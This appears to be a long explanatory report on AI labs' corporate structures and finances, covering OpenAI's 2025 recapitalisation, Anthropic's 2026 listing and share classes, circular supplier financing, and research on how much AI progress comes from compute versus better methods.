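On 27 December 2024 OpenAI said that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, at a value supported by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider investors' interests, a feature it had presented in 2019 as a protection for its mission.

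The plan would have removed the profit cap and ended the nonprofit's control. Investors' objections to capped stakes were a good argument for removing the cap but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control, since a company can sell ordinary shares even if a nonprofit appoints its board.

Former employees objected in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit, writing that nonprofit control had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard" of its mission. In April 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general of California and Delaware an open letter, signed by former employees and by scholars including Geoffrey Hinton. The campaign's later *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the December plan would have left the nonprofit with no more say over OpenAI's models than any other minority shareholder, and that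 only shareholders could have sued the company for neglecting its mission.

Charities also argued about the price. Buyers usually pay extra for a stake that gives them control of a company, which is called a control premium. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that the premium for OpenAI was at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit's entire proposed stake was worth about $30 billion, so by Weissman's estimate the nonprofit would have received nothing for its claim on profits. Musk then offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI dismissed this as a sham bid by a competitor, but critics could now cite a much higher figure.

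In April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to properly value the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. The coalition compared the case to the conversion of nonprofit health providers into for-profit companies in the 1990s.

### How the attorneys general changed the plan

The public usually can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, so state attorneys general bring such suits on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the proposal. Rob Bonta, California's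 attorney general, supervises charitable assets held in that state and ran a review alongside hers.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Altman said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's office says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a hostile takeover. In February it was already considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for that purpose, according to a *Financial Times* report that Not For Private Gain cites.

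Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the charities were wrong to say the company planned to eliminate the nonprofit's control. The lawyers' statement was accurate by then, but the charities had written in April, when the December plan was still in place.

OpenAI still intended to remove the cap. Altman wrote that a cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition keeps OpenAI's profits moderate, few investors will reach their caps, and removing the caps gains them little. The change is valuable to investors only if there is a real chance of enormous profits, which is the case the cap was meant for.

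PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports that Altman also said the revised plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". So OpenAI did not have to end nonprofit control to raise capital. Investors accepted a board they could not choose, as long as they got ordinary shares.

### The recapitalisation of 28 October 2025

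OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, valued at about $500 billion. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. OpenAI says the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but has not disclosed how much.

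The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new voting shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% and still choose the company's directors.

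Shareholders other than the Foundation can't appoint directors, but they can vote to remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares must vote in favour. That figure would fall to 78% if new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

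The Foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board.

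Most of these terms are commitments that the two attorneys general demanded in exchange for not objecting. The company must also report publicly on its mission every year, which Delaware law does not require. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for the Class N shares, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court but no automatic veto.

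The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At first every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that role in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. These nine must supervise decisions they made as directors of the company.

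### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft also had to consent, and it gained a lot in exchange. Its returns are no longer capped. It can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI can still end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement by declaring that it has reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim.

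Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which gave OpenAI more freedom to buy it elsewhere, but OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That is 25 times the hardware budget that Sutskever had thought in 2017 would be enough for AGI. The companies relaxed their terms again in 2026, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and that OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider.

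### Before and after

| | 2019 structure | After 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | A limit on each investor's and employee's return, lower in later rounds | None |
| Claim on surplus | Everything above the caps goes to the nonprofit | The Foundation has 26% and a warrant, like any shareholder with those holdings |
| Power to appoint | The nonprofit's board runs the company through the general partner it controls | The Foundation appoints all the company's directors; it can remove them, and so can two-thirds of shareholders, within limits |
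| Legal duty | The mission comes before profit in every decision | The mission alone counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance it against other interests |

How much the nonprofit gave up financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Its old claim can be estimated as an ordinary stake, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. OpenAI never disclosed what the caps added up to, so the next table uses two guesses, $500 billion and $2 trillion. The table assumes that OpenAI eventually pays out its whole value, that all other holders reach their caps together, that the Foundation keeps its 26%, and that OpenAI would be worth the same under either structure. It leaves out the warrant.

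| Total value paid out | Old claim, caps of $500 billion | Old claim, caps of $2 trillion | New claim, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit's old claim was to whatever remained after everyone else had been paid in full. That claim is worth more than a 26% stake once the total payout passes about 1.35 times the sum of the caps, the point at which the remainder equals 26% of the payout. This threshold is $676 billion with the lower caps and $2.7 trillion with the higher ones. At payouts well below that threshold, the 26% stake is worth far more.

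The warrant could narrow the gap at the highest valuations. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise in the share price would take OpenAI's value to about $5 trillion, so the warrant could pay out in the table's last row. But to match the old claim in that row, the Foundation would need to own 80% to 95% of the company, more than three times its present stake.

OpenAI would dispute the last assumption, since it argued it could not raise enough money under the old structure. With the higher caps, the old claim on a $10 trillion company is worth about three times the new one, so the change benefits the nonprofit on average only if it makes such a valuation more than three times as likely.

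### The case for the new structure and the case against it

OpenAI's strongest argument is that the new structure gives the nonprofit resources sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, writes that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure it had to wait for investors to reach their caps, and it began 2025 with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes a tax filing showing that by the end of that year it held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, probably the warrant. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI. So far it has spent very little of this wealth, making about $41 million in grants in 2025. To spend much more, it will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them.

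Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December plan. It welcomed the committee's power to halt a release and the attorneys general's continuing oversight. It objected that the mission comes first only on safety and security, which leaves out decisions such as lobbying. It also questioned whether part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without their own staff. It warned that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, since the extra shares depend on a tenfold rise in price.

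Not For Private Gain was pleased that the company must follow OpenAI's Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI first. But OpenAI did not write that promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, and the group thinks it must be there to be legally binding.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Weissman went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The old board tried to impose its judgement in 2023, but its decision lasted only four days. Employees can still leave, and they now own shares with no cap on their value. But the safety committee's power to delay a model may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because a delay gives employees much less reason to quit.

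## Stock markets, debt and voting control in 2026

OpenAI removed its profit cap in 2025 so that private investors could buy ordinary shares. A year later, private investors were no longer the main source of new money for AI. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had sold shares to the public, and the cloud companies that supply the labs were borrowing heavily to build data centres.

### Why private money was no longer enough

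A private company sells its shares mostly to investment funds, other companies and rich people, while a listed company can also sell to index funds and the general public. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in a round that valued it at $965 billion. But another round of that size would not have covered the $70.7 billion it had to pay in the year from 30 September under contracts it had already signed, nearly all of them for computing.

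However, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, enough to pay that year's bill without listing. The stock market money was for later years, when the bills would be larger. A listing also lets staff and early investors sell their shares, which would appeal to them even if computing were cheap.

Cloud companies can borrow more easily than labs because they have steady profits and plenty of assets. So a cloud company often borrows to build a data centre, and a lab rents it on a long contract. The lab avoids the debt but has to pay rent for the length of the contract.

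### Anthropic's revenue, losses and commitments

A company that wants to list in the United States must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, describing its finances and risks. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times in November.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter results from the first amendment. Revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It had spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost more than long ones. A lab that orders too little computing has to rent the rest at short notice, but if it orders too much, it has to pay for chips it doesn't need.

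Some of Anthropic's reported losses were much larger, but they involved little cash. Suppose an investor holds a $4 billion convertible note, and the shares it would convert into rise in value to $10 billion. The lab's accounts may then show a $6 billion loss, because the lab owes the investor something worth $6 billion more. According to Mowshowitz, this explains most of an $80 billion loss in the S-1, and Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

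Anthropic's future commitments drew more attention than any other figure. The first amendment put them at $895.4 billion, and the second raised them to $900.9 billion. The rows of the table overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total, with some payments as late as 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
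| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion |
| Subject to conditions or termination rights | $213.8 billion |

The first three figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The last comes from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and refers to the slightly lower total in the first amendment. It means Anthropic may be able to escape almost a quarter of the commitments, but the company has much less freedom with its three big cloud suppliers. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver that capacity.

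Anthropic has about $248 billion, including the cash it already held and the roughly $117 billion it kept from the November share sales. It has $451.6 billion due over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, and its ability to pay depends heavily on revenue. The table gives a rough comparison of the amount due with three levels of revenue over that period.

| Average quarterly revenue | Total revenue | Revenue minus commitments | After adding $248 billion in cash |
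|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion (half the latest figure) | $145 billion | −$307 billion | −$59 billion |
| $17 billion (no growth) | $289 billion | −$163 billion | $85 billion |
| $34 billion (double) | $578 billion | $126 billion | $374 billion |

The money in the last column has to cover salaries and every other cost. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would have about $20 billion a year for these, so it could probably keep going for a long time. If its revenue halved and didn't recover, it would have to cancel contracts or raise more money.

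### The listing

As of 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Because demand was strong, Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it and a few existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

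Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. The new shares issued to raise all this money came to only about 8% of the company, so the existing owners' combined stake shrank only slightly.

Investors disagreed widely about what Anthropic was worth. Its shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The next day they closed at $88.91. In October the research firm New Constructs had said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its value at the offer price.

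### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of the company's five classes of shares, which divide profits and votes in different ways.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
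| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares, unrelated to the OpenAI shares of the same name, continue its earlier practice of taking money from cloud companies without giving them votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares. Anthropic has also given a Public Benefit Fund about 5% of the company in Class N shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price.

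Class F is a single share, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders keep 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many of their other shares they sell or give away. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together the founders own roughly 9% of the company, so after those gifts they would own about 2% and still have a majority of the general vote.

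A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders are members of the company that holds it. Anthropic warns that, while the Class F share exists, buyers of Class A shares will usually have no influence on the result of a shareholder vote.

This kind of founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The need for computing therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes, but strong demand from investors helps explain how they got them. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve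 the plan.

### Who elects the directors

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders have a majority of that vote, so they can choose all three.

Private investors lost influence when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a forum user called loops (2026), describes the board in October 2026, when the holders of preferred shares, a type of stock that investors usually buy in private rounds, still elected one director. Ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the trust elected the other four. So in the month of its largest fundraising, Anthropic gave its founders control of a seat that had belonged to investors.

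In October the trust was also temporarily without its majority, because the trustees had not filled one of its four seats since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and in most cases the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors. None of the four trustees in office at the time of the listing was mainly an AI researcher. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate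 governance rather than for AI safety.

The trust and the founders can block each other on some questions. Under Delaware law, a company's board must propose most changes to its charter before the shareholders vote on them. If Anthropic's founders wanted to end its status as a public benefit corporation, for example, the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change. If those directors proposed a change the founders opposed, the founders could vote it down.

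### Could the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would have to change the trust itself or take away its powers, because their votes don't count in electing directors to the trust's four seats.

Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trust. But loops found nothing in the October 2026 charter that let them do so. Shareholders would have needed the trust's consent to turn its Class T share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that any power to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

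Whether the claim is right depends on how the votes are counted. If a change needs 75% of the general vote, the founders, who have 50.1% through Class F, would also need about half of the Class A votes. They own roughly a seventh of the Class A shares. To make up the rest without outside investors, employees would have to supply more than a third of all Class A votes. Employees probably don't own that many shares, so the founders would probably need some outside support.

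If employees instead vote as a separate group, through Class E, the founders might need the support of only a majority of the staff. The available descriptions fit this arrangement better. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI writes that they vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz read the filing closely, so his claim is probably right, at least for some changes to the trust.

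OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its board in 2023 although they had no legal power to do so. Anthropic's structure may give a similar alliance a legal way to win, but it also lets employees prevent this by withholding their votes, which the founders would need. The trust can defend itself too, because its directors can dismiss the chief executive and, as Morley and colleagues write, it is entitled to "advance notice of certain key actions" that may materially affect the company.

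### SpaceX, OpenAI and Zhipu

xAI gave up its independence before it reached the stock market. Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status the next year. In February 2026 SpaceX bought it with SpaceX shares, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger mainly changed who paid for xAI's computing. In 2018 he had wanted to fund OpenAI through Tesla in much the same way.

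SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share, and its shares rose 19% on the first day. Each share was a stake in a rocket business, a satellite internet business and an AI lab. SpaceX could spend money from all three on chips, and no trust or nonprofit chose its directors. The lab's funding resembles DeepMind's inside Google, except that one person has most of SpaceX's votes.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in the same month. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's documents before the public sees them, and it doesn't commit the company to selling shares. In September Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) describes the company as putting safety first.

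OpenAI may also have delayed its IPO for financial reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) adds that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion so far, and that its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. These difficulties were a good reason to postpone a listing, whatever OpenAI's leaders think about safety. They also show that offering ordinary shares without a profit cap doesn't guarantee that investors will buy them.

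Chinese labs used the stock market to raise much smaller sums. Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million). Anthropic's public offering raised about 170 times as much. But Zhipu needed the money just as badly, since it spent about seven times its revenue on research and development in 2024. It also had fewer private investors to ask, because the US government restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies.

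### How suppliers' money comes back to them

Several of the companies that bought Anthropic's shares also sell it chips or computing. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the investment returns to the investors as sales. A simple example has three steps:

1. A chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab.
2. The lab pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing.
3. The cloud company buys $6 billion of chips from the chip maker.

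| Company | Cash in | Cash out | Sales it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $6 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Lab | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Cloud company | $10 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |

The chip maker and the cloud company report $16 billion in combined sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The lab does get real computing power, which it can use to build a product that people buy. If the product sells, the chip maker has helped a customer get started. If it doesn't, the chip maker's shares in the lab lose value just as its own sales fall, and the cloud company has chips that nobody wants to rent. If the cloud company borrowed to buy them, its lenders may lose money too.

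Zinner reports that Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Broadcom could therefore lose money as a supplier, a lender and a shareholder if Anthropic got into trouble.

Of the $26 billion from suppliers, $12.5 billion was money they had already promised, which arrived sooner and without the original conditions. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more under certain conditions, and the $10 billion it paid in November reduced that to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid counts towards that.

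Suppliers paid for a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Their $26 billion was about a fifth of the money from the November share sales, and Google's $10 billion was 8% of the minimum that Anthropic owes it. Anthropic will need customers or new investors to pay for most of the rest.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England had already warned in 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched. It was also concerned that these companies were borrowing more, because a sharp fall in their value could then cause losses for lenders that spread through the financial system.

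The best reply is that customers are already paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and at the latest rate the company takes in as much in less than five months as its suppliers invested in November. Its commitments from October 2026 to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about 56% to cover those commitments, which would take less than six months if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter.

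But that growth rate had already fallen from about 144% in the previous quarter. The commitments last for years, so revenue has to reach the right level and stay there. Anthropic's sales are also poor evidence about weaker companies that have borrowed for the same boom. Revenue growth makes it less likely that the whole boom depends on circular deals, but losses could still spread in the way the Bank described.

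### Training models and serving customers

Scaling laws can justify only part of this spending, because they are about training. Labs also buy chips to answer customers' questions, and they would need those chips even if larger models had stopped getting better.

Most of the money went to research at first. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to serving users. Most of the other $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

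The balance between research and serving customers may have shifted since then, because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at just under $10 billion. If serving customers took 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, a figure chosen for illustration, that would be $6.8 billion of the total, leaving about $3 billion for research and training. At 20 cents it would be $3.4 billion, and research and training would still take most of the money.

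The two kinds of spending carry different risks. Computing for customers pays for itself as long as they pay more than it costs. Training pays off only if the new model keeps old customers or attracts new ones. Long contracts make the two risks harder to separate, because a lab can use most of the same chips for either purpose. If demand falls, it can use the idle chips for training, but it still has to find the money for the rent.

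## How much of AI progress scaling explains

Labs pay for huge training runs because they expect more compute to produce better models. But training methods also improved while budgets grew. If better methods produced most of the progress, the labs may have needed much less money than they raised.

### How to separate compute from methods

Researchers measure how much a new method improves on an old one by the compute it saves. If it reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it is ten times as efficient. Rerunning every old method at every size would cost too much, so they usually collect published results, fit a scaling law with an extra term for the year, and calculate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

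Suppose a lab uses 100 times as much compute as before, and its methods become 10 times as efficient. With its old methods, the lab would have needed 1,000 times the original compute (100 × 10) to produce an equally good model. Researchers call this combined figure effective compute.

According to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss that started at 3.0 would then fall as follows:

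| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| Methods 10 times as efficient | 2.67 |
| 100 times the compute | 2.38 |
| Both | 2.12 |

The extra compute lowers the loss by 0.62 if the lab adds it first, but by only 0.55 if the lab improves its methods first. Researchers often average over the possible orders to get an estimate called a Shapley value, which here attributes two-thirds of the total fall of 0.88 to compute.

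### Estimates from published results

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Other researchers had tested most of these models on the same few collections of text, so old and new results were comparable. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it.

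"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, it estimated that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient, while training compute had grown about a million-fold. Compute therefore contributed 6 factors of ten and better methods about 4.3, so compute accounts for about 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

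Compute's share also grew over time. By their Shapley estimates, more parameters and data explain 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, and 93% of the improvement from an early Transformer to GPT-3.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% range for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that means methods became between 340 times and 100 million times as efficient. If compute grew a million-fold over the same period, its share of the progress could be from 43% to 70%.

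The main difficulty is that labs adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data which one helped. The formula also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

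*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on a harder version of the MMLU exam, allowing for differences between labs. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The methods that all labs shared became 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

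The growth figure may be too high, because OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period. If the increase is measured from Llama 2, the best model in the first part of the data, it implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run it knows of.

Methods mattered much more for cheaper models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. A lab can therefore match older models on a much smaller budget, but this does not help it much if it wants the best model.

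### Gains that appear only at large scale

Both studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small networks with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

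Unlike the other changes, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer brought an advantage that grew with the amount of compute. A modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets |
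|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total savings, measured in orders of magnitude, and both save more as compute budgets grow. With a budget of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20.

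The extrapolation runs from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each to the compute budgets of 2023, which were more than 100,000 times larger. A small error in the measured trend would shift the result a lot, but the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the gap between the networks' trends 25% larger or smaller.

If this is right, the division of progress between ideas and compute is partly arbitrary. Labs got more out of the Transformer in 2023 than in 2017 because they had far more chips. A study that compares models from the two years counts this extra gain as better methods, even though the labs bought it with larger budgets. Whether a study finds any progress at all can even depend on which models it uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger modern Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency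 compared with LSTMs, and nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this in a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 10,000 (100 × 100). Better methods would not raise capability, because the lab lacks the compute to use the ones it has. But ten times as much compute would raise it 100-fold, to 1 million.

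The same paper points out that researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have found methods that work well on small machines. So the experiments do not show that progress would have stopped without more compute.

They do suggest that scarce compute can keep researchers from recognizing good ideas. A method that helps only a little in a small test may look unimportant to a researcher who can't run a large one. This fits Legg's 2009 argument that faster computers help researchers find the right algorithm.

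### Better data and competing estimates

Some of the progress that seems to come from better methods comes from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of network designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the gains multiplied, so these gains overlapped too.

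The budget was about a 30,000th of GPT-3's, and careful filtering may help large models less because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that network design hardly mattered. They think it mattered mainly because it kept large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible for labs to use more compute.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability. This method can exaggerate progress, because a small model may be trained on the answers of a larger one, and the usual count leaves out the larger model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

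| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Published results, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Epoch AI | Ho's later best guess, counting all stages of training | 10 times (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16 to 60 times |

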